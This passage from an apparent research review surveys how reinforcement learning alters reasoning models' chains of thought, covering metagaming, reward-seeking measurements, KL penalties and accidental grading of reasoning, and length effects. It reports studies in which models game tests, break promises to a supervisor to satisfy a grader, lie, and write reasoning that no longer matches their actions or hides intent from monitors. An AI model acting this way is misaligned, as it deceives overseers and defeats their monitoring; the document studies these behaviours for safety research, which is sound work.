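The reasoning also misled weaker judges. Howe and Carroll asked an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B whether each answer obeyed the principles, first without the chain of thought and then with it. As training went on, the copy more often caught a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. Gemini made this mistake in at most 2 of 60 cases. Showing the chain of thought to small, cheap models can make them worse at monitoring.

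The experiment doesn't directly test Baum's argument. The principles appeared only after training, so training can't have selected for excuses about them. Training seems instead to have given the model a fixed preference, and the model then wrote whatever reasoning connected its instructions to that preference. The harmful requests may be an exception, because the original model already tended to refuse them and training might have favoured chains of thought that overcame this tendency. The usual prompt also asked the model for its view of the right answer before it considered the principles, which encourages rationalisation. With a stricter prompt, the models obeyed more often, and motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less smoothly. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on tasks that a model could answer without written reasoning.

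A model can also learn motivated reasoning without undergoing reinforcement learning itself. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) fine-tuned three models on responses from a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised choosing them. All three became motivated reasoners. This could happen even when the training examples were dilemmas that allowed either choice, so no response broke a rule.

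Finding motivated reasoning in a released model does not show that the model's own reward caused it. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) found many cases in current models. Agents had to assign work on behalf of employees, two of whom had privately refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them. When another agent asked for reasons, the agents could not be honest, keep the secret and get the assignment they wanted all at once. Of 135 open-weight agents that tried to avoid the colleague, 107 gave false or misleading reasons. In their chains of thought, agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim and still concluded that the claim wasn't false. The study involved no training, and the agents had an ethical motive for hiding the truth.

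### Reasoning about the grader

In all of these cases the chain of thought is about the task, but a model can also reason about whoever is scoring it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call this metagaming, after tabletop players who use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. They define it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario's story. If a user says that a program has to pass certain tests, a model that thinks about those tests is just paying attention to its instructions, but one that wonders whether a hidden test will detect a trick is metagaming. This is true even if the model is wrong about the hidden test or doesn't act on the thought.

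Researchers followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model stated that the scenario was a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment tasks. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in Log Falsification, where the model is under pressure to falsify records, metagaming rose while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

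The increase also depended on incentives. In one test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and over training it reasoned more and more about being evaluated. This reasoning did not increase when they said that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

However, cheating did not increase along with metagaming. OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking in the training environments over this period. In a test that gave the model a chance to lie to a safety board, the rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start. This fits the toy model in *Physics of RL*, where diverse tasks were enough for metagaming to spread.

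Between the end of this stage and the released o3, metagaming hardly changed on an impossible coding task (62.1% to 58.3%), more than doubled in the test about blocking deployment (23.5% to 54.5%) and almost vanished in Log Falsification (54.9% to 2.7%), where misaligned actions also fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model in Log Falsification came to behave well for better reasons or merely stopped mentioning the grader. In real use, they confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the ChatGPT turns they sampled.

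A model's silence about the grader is weak evidence that it isn't acting to satisfy the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of test transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. The researchers therefore measured behaviour, defining a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards change what it does.

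To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. For one copy of a model, the documents described a grader that rewards a coding style f and users who prefer the opposite style. For a second copy, they swapped the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code from prompts that mentioned neither. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f, users don't) − rate of f (users want f, grader doesn't)

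The opposed preferences separate reward-seeking from ordinary helpfulness. A model that reads only that graders like a certain style may reasonably infer that users like it too, and write that way to please them. It can't reasonably infer this when the documents describe users as preferring the opposite. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. On the other three coding tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

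They then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, again before safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

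The most striking result concerns honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty, and the other set reversed the two. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
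|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, concludes that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and plans to make the promise and break it, which it calls "explicit deception". The reasoning is readable and coherent, and it evidently drives the action. It is good reasoning by most of the qualities in the first section, but it serves the proxy reward instead of the true objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives a simpler example. A user asks for a random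 odd number, a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

It is less certain that the reward caused the change. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the researchers found that alternatives such as better recall of the documents did not adequately explain it. But they had no run that differed only in its reward. Models trained to exploit their rewards did have larger gaps than the original models. On one coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

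The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. The results may differ because OpenAI's training involved far more optimisation or more exploitable tasks, or because o3 knows more about how developers train models, but nobody has separated these explanations.

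Confusion about instructions can also look like reward-seeking. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents worked on code with a test that contradicted the specification. Two Claude models followed the specification. Five other models cheated to satisfy the test in 88% of episodes, and some justified it in their reasoning by calling the tests "the source of truth". When the researchers added one sentence stating whether the specification or the test had priority, none of the models cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 of those the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

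The five models may have honestly misread what the user wanted. But a reward-seeking model would also change its behaviour if it took the added sentence as a clue to how the grader would score it. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the user's wishes clear and change only what the model believes about the grader.

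## Rewards applied to the reasoning text itself

Developers can also score what the chain of thought says and how it is written. They may want it to be shorter and therefore cheaper to produce, or easier for a reader to check. Some also have a second model, called a monitor, read the chain of thought for signs that the first model is cheating or about to do something harmful. A monitor is useful only if the text is a good guide to what the first model does, a property called monitorability. Rewarding the text can improve monitorability or ruin it, depending largely on what the reward for the answer requires.

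### Aligned, orthogonal and conflicting rewards

In 2026, Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict the effect before training. They split the total reward into two parts:

R = R_out(o) + R_text(z)

Here o is the final output and z is the chain of thought. The output reward favours whatever computation leads to a high-scoring output, while the text reward acts only on the words in the chain of thought. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that these words match the computation at the start of training, because current models tend to write down the important steps when they solve hard problems.

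A reasoning text is accurate here if it describes a computation that earns a high output reward. The text reward and the output reward conflict if no accurate text earns a high text reward, and they are orthogonal if some accurate text does. They are aligned if the model can't write text that earns a high text reward without doing computation that improves its output.

A reward for logically sound steps is aligned with a reward for right answers. For example, to simplify 16/64 soundly, a model has to find a common factor, which also leads it to 1/4. This assumes a good step scorer, and *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that even an accurate one can encourage padding.

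A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal. "DIVIDE BOTH BY 16" and "CROSS OUT THE SIXES" earn it equally, so the reward gives the model no incentive to misdescribe its method. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language is probably orthogonal too, since it restricts the words the model uses but not what it can describe with them.

As an example of conflicting rewards, Kaufmann and colleagues used a task in which the model follows a series of coin flips and reports the final state. The model had to keep track of the coin as it went, but a length penalty discouraged it from doing so in full sentences. It learned to use abbreviations that still supported the right answer but no longer made clear to a reader what it was working on, so a monitor looking for reasoning about coins could no longer rely on the text.

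Kaufmann and colleagues classified several text rewards as conflicting, orthogonal or aligned, then tested them on this task and a coding task. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. The conflicting rewards were also considerably harder to optimise, which the researchers attribute to the models' strong initial tendency to write what they are computing. This may explain why some earlier experiments put pressure on the chain of thought without reducing monitorability, since the pressure may have been too weak or too brief.

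The category depends on both the text reward and the output reward, so the same text reward can be harmless on one task and damaging on another. A length penalty is orthogonal if a model pads its reasoning, because a shorter text can still describe all the work. A penalty for mentioning misconduct is harmless if the output reward doesn't favour misconduct. If it does, the penalty can teach the model to stop mentioning misconduct while still engaging in it, as OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported. A developer therefore has to know which behaviours the output reward reinforces to classify a pair correctly.

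The framework also applies mainly to tasks where the model needs its written reasoning. On the puzzles where Yu and colleagues found that the chain of thought hardly affected the answer, a text reward could change the words with almost no loss of accuracy, so the difficulty of optimising conflicting rewards would do little to protect the reasoning text.

### Making reasoning shorter or clearer

A length penalty does less damage to a large model than the coin-flip result might suggest. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with a length penalty that applied only when the answer was right. Another model then rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

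| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The scores were still falling when training stopped. They are also one model's ratings of the text, so they can't show whether the remaining reasoning produced the answer.

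Anwar and colleagues then tried to repair the damage with a different text reward. For each question x, the model writes n chains of thought z and outputs o. The reward for attempt i is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

where |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens. The reward is high when an output is more probable after its own chain of thought than after the other chains for the same question. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, and the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer were equally probable after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would tell a monitor nothing new about the answer.

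A model could raise this reward by inventing a private code that linked its chains to its outputs. To discourage this, the researchers penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain. After the 200 steps of compression, this training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%.

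They also applied it to a coding model whose reasoning gave a monitor almost no warning when its programs passed the visible tests but failed others. The monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model for longer chains, regardless of content, raised the detection rate to just 3.9%. These gains are useful, but they concern how much the text reveals, and a chain that openly crosses out the sixes is still invalid even though it predicts the answer very well.

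Other researchers reward text for being easy to check. Kirchner and Chen (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems could make its solutions less legible. They trained small verifiers to predict whether a solution was correct, and rewarded a "helpful" model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. They also rewarded a "sneaky" model for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, which gave the verifier harder examples to learn from. As training went on, people became more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions, although its training did not use their judgements.

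Rewarding one model for both correctness and checkability can reduce its accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls this loss the legibility tax. To avoid it, the paper leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second model to translate the solution into a form that a verifier can check. This improved legibility without lowering accuracy. According to the paper, the tax may have had another cause, since the model in the original prover-verifier game wrote its solution without reasoning first. Under the new method, the solver also receives no reward for legibility, but its own chain of thought doesn't become any clearer.

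### The KL penalty as a hidden text reward

A developer can influence the chain of thought without scoring it. Many training runs include a KL penalty, partly to keep the text readable. The penalty normally applies to every token, including those in the chain of thought, so in effect it rewards reasoning that resembles the original model's.

Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the consequences in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (2026). They trained models on programming problems that the models could solve less than 2% of the time. The environment had three known flaws that let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. In the instructions, the researchers described the flaws and asked the model not to use them, but they based the reward on passing the tests.

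Olmo 3 32B learned to exploit the flaws with or without the KL penalty. Its chain of thought generally matched what the program did when there was no penalty. With the penalty, the behaviour changed but the reasoning stayed much closer to its old form, and the mismatch was consistently larger across three repetitions. The penalty is not the only possible cause of the mismatch, because in a single pair of runs with Qwen2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning failed to match the behaviour even without the penalty, rising to nearly 100% with it.

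The reason is easiest to see by splitting the penalty into two parts:

KL(total) = KL(reasoning) + KL(output, given the reasoning)

Suppose the original model discusses a flaw in one attempt in 1,000 and exploits it in half of those. In the other 999 it reasons as usual and exploits the flaw 1% of the time. A policy that always discusses the flaw and exploits it has moved −ln(0.001 × 0.5), or about 7.6 nats, from the original model, while one that always reasons as usual and exploits the flaw has moved −ln(0.999 × 0.01), or about 4.6 nats. Both pass the tests equally often, so the penalty favours the second policy, whose reasoning no longer matches its behaviour. Without the penalty, the two earn the same reward, so nothing favours the usual reasoning over reasoning that discusses the flaw.

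The result reverses if the model needs the reasoning to find the exploit. If the original model exploited the flaw only once in 100,000 attempts when reasoning as usual, the second policy would have moved by 11.5 nats, and the penalty would favour matching reasoning. UK AISI therefore expects a mismatch only when the exploit is simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. In several test environments, its researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always find known exploits without it when asked.

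They connect this to Kaufmann and colleagues' framework by treating the KL penalty as an implicit text reward that can conflict with the output reward. Two further runs support this explanation. Applying the KL penalty only to the output roughly halved the rate of mismatches. Adding a small explicit penalty for mismatches (0.5 points, compared with 4 for passing) made the reasoning match the behaviour almost every time. But this trains the model against the same judge model that measures mismatches, and the researchers are unsure whether the judge would stay reliable.

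Models that exploited the flaws and said so in their reasoning also misbehaved about three times as often on unrelated tests. UK AISI suggests that openly reasoning about bad behaviour may make a model absorb it more deeply.

The finding is good evidence that a KL penalty can make a model's reasoning text stop matching its behaviour, but it provides little information about how often this happens in commercial training. The same three easy exploits worked on every problem in the experiment, and companies rarely disclose whether they use such a penalty.

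### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid scoring the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, so that it stays useful for monitoring, but both have done it by mistake. In its alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a limited group of partners in April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes. In some cases the code included preference models, whose scores could depend on the content of the reasoning. The affected episodes involved operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

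Anthropic does not know whether this significantly changed the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes its reasoning text as generally legible and predictive of its actions. The model did just as well on mathematics problems when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it wasn't relying on hidden meanings in the wording. That test can't detect whether the model had stopped mentioning something. In a separate test, models tried to finish a secret side task without a monitor noticing. With long chains of thought, this model succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic interprets this as a modest increase in the model's control over its reasoning text. Both the accident and the model's greater general ability might have contributed.

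*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, points to an earlier, smaller error in the training of Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end. Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs were faulty, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Developers can check for such rare errors with an automated test that changes only the chain of thought and measures whether the reward changes.

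According to a summary on the investment site Webull, a later Anthropic risk report estimated that at least 2.7% of episodes for the newer models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were affected. New controls are meant to reduce this below 0.1%.

Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning text free of reward pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. A new automated scanning system had detected the problem. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

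OpenAI showed a draft of its investigation to Redwood Research, which mostly agreed with it in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review examines two main pieces of evidence. First, seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. Second, OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

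Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying the models. But the comparison of graders is not very sensitive. If two graders without access disagree on 3% of attempts, the comparison could easily miss an effect on 1% of attempts.

The remaining concern is about remarks too rare to affect an average score. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. If the model mentioned a worrying goal in 0.1% of those, the remarks would appear in about 15 episodes in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times too high.) If the grader lowered the reward only in those episodes, training might remove the remarks without changing the monitorability score. A monitor would probably still catch the model attempting something harmful, but the developers would have lost evidence about its goals.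 Redwood Research tentatively estimates about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed worrying statements.

The amount of training needed to remove such remarks is hard to calculate. If the affected grader subtracts one point for a remark and scores 1.5% of episodes, a remark lowers the reward by 0.015 points on average. Under the simplified training rule from the section on Goodhart's law, with η = 1, a rare remark would become half as common about every 46 steps. Halving would take far longer under Reflection AI's equation, in which rare habits change much more slowly.

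OpenAI tested the question experimentally and found that various amounts of reinforcement learning did not change several properties of the chain of thought. All but one of the experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the training of any of the released models had. Redwood Research found this convincing for the properties tested, but rare admissions might change at a different speed during training, so it asked OpenAI to test those directly.

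### Pressure from outside the chain of thought

Keeping graders away from the chain of thought does not fully protect it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warned of indirect pressure before these accidents came to light. It argues that developers who use the chain of thought to find and repair flawed training tasks may gradually select for models whose reasoning does not reveal the flaws.

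Rewards on the output can also affect the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models express less of their reasoning in the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents are not the main reason. He thinks Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their replies, so training that makes the replies look good changes the reasoning too.

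Habits can also pass from one model to the next. Anthropic begins this stage of training with transcripts from earlier Claude models, which learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest of these models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' lack of control over their reasoning text as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase that control, and that better base models could do more without written reasoning. OpenAI calls control over the chain of thought and ability without it imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through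 their chains of thought as they become more capable.

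## Length, odd language and unused text in reasoning

Training can change the length and wording of a model's reasoning even when the reward doesn't score either one. Many of these changes don't raise the reward, so they aren't reward hacking. Some come from the training algorithm, and others from the software that runs the finished model.

### Why wrong answers grow longer

In its original form, GRPO divides each attempt's contribution to the update by the attempt's length. Leaving clipping aside, every token in an attempt with advantage A and |o| tokens gets a weight of

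A / |o|

A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is therefore penalized 0.002 per token if it is 500 tokens long, but only 0.0005 per token if it is 2,000 tokens long.

GRPO favours short right answers and long wrong ones, as Liu and colleagues point out, because it divides each response's loss by its length. Suppose a model has made a mistake and can either stop at 500 tokens or carry on to 2,000, with a wrong answer either way. Training discourages stopping four times as strongly as carrying on, so carrying on becomes more common. If both answers were right, with an advantage of +1, the same division would favour stopping.

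This is a fault in the algorithm, because both wrong answers get a reward of 0. Liu and colleagues corrected it by dividing by a constant instead of the attempt's length, and they also dropped the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems with the original and corrected versions, using the same reward. Attempts grew longer in both runs while the reward was rising quickly. With the original version, they kept growing after the rise in reward slowed, but the corrected version largely prevented this. The corrected version also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, and overall accuracy was similar.

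They found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of proximal policy optimisation, although the published formula doesn't include it. This bug may partly explain why answers lengthened in such runs, which some researchers took as a sign of emerging reasoning skill. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides independent support from a comparison of two versions of a simpler training method. Training with the version that used both right and wrong answers led to longer outputs than training with the version that used only right ones.

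It is less clear how much the bias matters in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong attempts roughly balance within each GRPO step, so the effect on training is small. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if length had nothing to do with correctness, the pushes towards longer and shorter answers would cancel on average. The bias has a net effect only when the text or the question contains some sign that the answer will be wrong, such as a derivation that has got stuck.

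The effect also depends on the starting model. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that GRPO's division left wrong answers much longer than right ones on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and made training unstable. Training was stable on a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the small model's attempts at a given question varied much less in length.

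The available corrections also have drawbacks. One averages over all the tokens in a group, but if the group has one right answer of 500 tokens and one wrong answer of 2,000, the wrong one gets 80% of the weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) concludes that neither way of averaging is fully satisfactory. Dividing by a constant makes the updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

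Other training settings can reverse the trend. In a preliminary experiment, Nohara and colleagues made many updates from each batch of attempts, and the model's answers became shorter and less accurate. When they made one update per batch, with the same reward, answers grew longer and accuracy held steady.

Still, some of the growth in length is useful. After 8,200 steps of training R1-Zero, DeepSeek raised the limit on each attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, length and performance both jumped at that point, which suggests that the extra text was not only an artefact.

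### Reasoning past the answer

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping. Guan, Li and colleagues measured it in six open-weight models on mathematics, science and programming in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026). They cut each chain of thought roughly every 256 tokens, had the model answer 16 times from each cut, and found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after that cut, and accuracy was 9 points lower at the end of the chain than at the cut.

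The 9-point loss may be an overestimate, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly high by chance. A typical chain had about 30 cuts. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at every cut, the highest of 30 independent measurements would average about 75%, and the method would give a loss of 25 points when the true loss was zero.

More wasted text also didn't mean a larger loss of accuracy. On MATH, 79% of the reasoning came after accuracy peaked, but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, 61% came after the peak and accuracy fell by 17 points. Most of the later steps neither raised nor lowered accuracy measurably.

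*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which leaves a right answer in place, from harmful overthinking, which replaces it with a wrong one. Qwen3's accuracy on the 2025 AIME would have risen from 58.3% to 91.7% if it had been stopped at the first point where it would have answered correctly. No real system could do this, because finding that point requires the answer key. A model that tries several candidates may also pass through the right one without having solved the problem. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, because on visual reasoning tests harmful overthinking occurred in 24% of the free-form questions that models solved at some point, compared with 11% of the multiple-choice ones, where lucky guesses are easier.

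They also tried a practical rule on visual reasoning models, stopping once the answer had stayed the same for two steps. This shortened the reasoning by 70% but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 63.2%. They report that early stopping also made harmful overthinking more common. However, their figures imply that the shortened chains contained a right answer more often than the full ones, which is impossible if the shortened chains are the beginnings of the full ones.

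Overthinking of this kind is wasteful and sometimes harmful, but it isn't reward hacking, because an outcome reward neither penalizes nor rewards extra text.

### What length penalties cost

Developers can charge for length by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The simplest version, which *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) uses in its experiments, is

R = y − L/L_max

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the reasoning and L_max is the limit. Suppose the limit is 16,000 tokens, and a model is right 50% of the time after 8,000 tokens of reasoning but only 10% of the time if it guesses at once. Reasoning earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average, and guessing earns about 0.1. The penalty has made guessing the better policy, and a model that learns to guess is now hacking the reward.

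Many developers therefore penalise only right answers, so that

R = 1 − γL for a right answer, and 0 for a wrong one

With γ = 1/16,000, reasoning earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and guessing still earns 0.1, so the model again has an incentive to reason. This version can still cause problems on easy questions. When every attempt in a group is right, their rewards differ only because of the penalty, and GRPO magnifies this small difference, as it did with padded steps. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance, and attributes this partly to a mismatch between the penalty and the question's difficulty.

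Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of three small models with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy usually peaked at a middle length. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer under a penalty, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens without one. On the harder 2025 AIME, however, the same model's accuracy kept rising with length, from 13.3% to 21.5%, so a penalty that improves accuracy on one set of problems can lower it on another.

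They also found why accuracy stops rising. As reasoning grew longer, the most common answer among a model's samples was right on more problems, but individual samples differed from it more often. If 55% of samples gave the right answer on each problem, the most common answer would always be right, but a user who asked once would get a wrong answer 45% of the time.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The averages below cover six benchmarks:

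| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 83.4% | 9,988 |
| Outcome reward, penalty on the whole answer | 42.6% | 79.5% | 5,146 |
| Outcome and step rewards, no penalty | 45.7% | 85.7% | 6,613 |
| Outcome and step rewards, adaptive penalty on steps | 46.5% | 86.5% | 4,367 |

The whole-answer penalty halved the length with no loss of average accuracy, but accuracy fell by about 4 points on MATH-500, the easiest of the mathematics benchmarks. The comparison is with the untrained model. Outcome training without a penalty would probably have raised accuracy, so the comparison may understate how much the penalty reduced it. With step rewards, the best penalty cut the length by a third without reducing accuracy.

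A length penalty that stays on for too long can remove reasoning altogether. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this in a model that suggests search queries. Under a fixed penalty, the model for a time wrote almost no reasoning. Further pressure then removed the reasoning phase before the model could keep its suggestions tied to the user's input without it. The report points out that a chain may be short because the user's intent was obvious or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input, so length alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

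Penalties can also make the remaining text harder to follow. In one case, a length penalty led a model to track coin flips in cryptic abbreviations.

### Text that training leaves behind

Without a length penalty, training does little to remove text that serves no purpose. Some AI safety researchers call such text vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function. In their account, text that merely accompanies right answers can become more common while it correlates with reward, then remain after the correlation disappears.

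The covariance rule from the section on Goodhart's law shows how this could happen. Suppose a model approves or rejects loan applications, and the reward secretly depends on the applicant's nationality. At first, 20% of its chains of thought mention nationality. Those chains lead to the rewarded decision 90% of the time, and the others 50% of the time. After five of the simplified training steps with η = 1, the share of chains that mention nationality reaches 55%. If the model then learns to use nationality without mentioning it, both kinds of chain succeed equally often and the covariance is zero, so about half of the chains will go on mentioning nationality even though this no longer affects the decision.

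Researchers trained a model on loan applications with hidden rules. One of them then made the trained model answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Its decisions were mostly the same, with a small drop in accuracy. The written reasoning was therefore mostly unnecessary by the end of training, even when it named the true rule.

How often the model mentioned the relevant fact also depended on the rule. If the reward favours applicants with a positive income, a chain in which the model writes that high income is good will usually end in the rewarded decision. If it favours applicants with a negative income, the same sensible remark leads to the wrong decision, and the model is unlikely to write that low income is good. Chains that don't mention income then earn more reward, so training reinforces them, and the model learns the perverse rule without stating it. This might also explain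 why outcome training often makes models more open about their reasons only at first.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a sudden rise in R1-Zero's use of the word "wait" during training, as the model began to reconsider its steps. But Liu and colleagues found "wait" and "Aha" in the base model's output before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model, but its responses that included reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

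Critics of the account argue that its best examples come from unusual tests, or from training that also scored the reasoning text. In one such case, researchers rewarded a model for claiming larger reimbursements and penalised it for openly planning to lie. The model wrote innocent reasoning but still inflated its claims, and it did so even when the researchers deleted the reasoning. That result fits the account, but the penalty on its reasoning could also have produced it.

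They also expect a length penalty to remove most unused text. Supporters of the account agree, but some worry that a penalty would encourage models to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. Others reply that long, useless text offers more room for hidden messages. On a task as simple as the loan decisions, a strong penalty would probably leave no reasoning for a monitor to read.

The deletion test also has a weakness, because a model that can answer without its reasoning may still use that reasoning when it is present. The loan experiment is therefore good evidence that the model did not need the text, but weaker evidence that the text had no effect.

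### Mixed languages and strange words

The best-documented change in wording is the mixture of English and Chinese in R1-Zero's reasoning. DeepSeek had trained the base model mainly on those two languages, and it noticed the mixing most when the training questions came in several languages. It trained the later R1 with the one-language reward described earlier, although this slightly reduced performance.

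A small loss from restricting the language doesn't show that the mixture carried special meaning. Bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence, and forbidding this might slow them down a little. Language mixing has also persisted in newer models. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context and were more common when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

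OpenAI's o3 developed an odd style in its chains of thought, which contain strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". On GPQA questions, it used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as ordinary web text does. Similar language appears in its successor, GPT-5. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reprints a fragment that includes the sentence "Ear illusions."

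### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1

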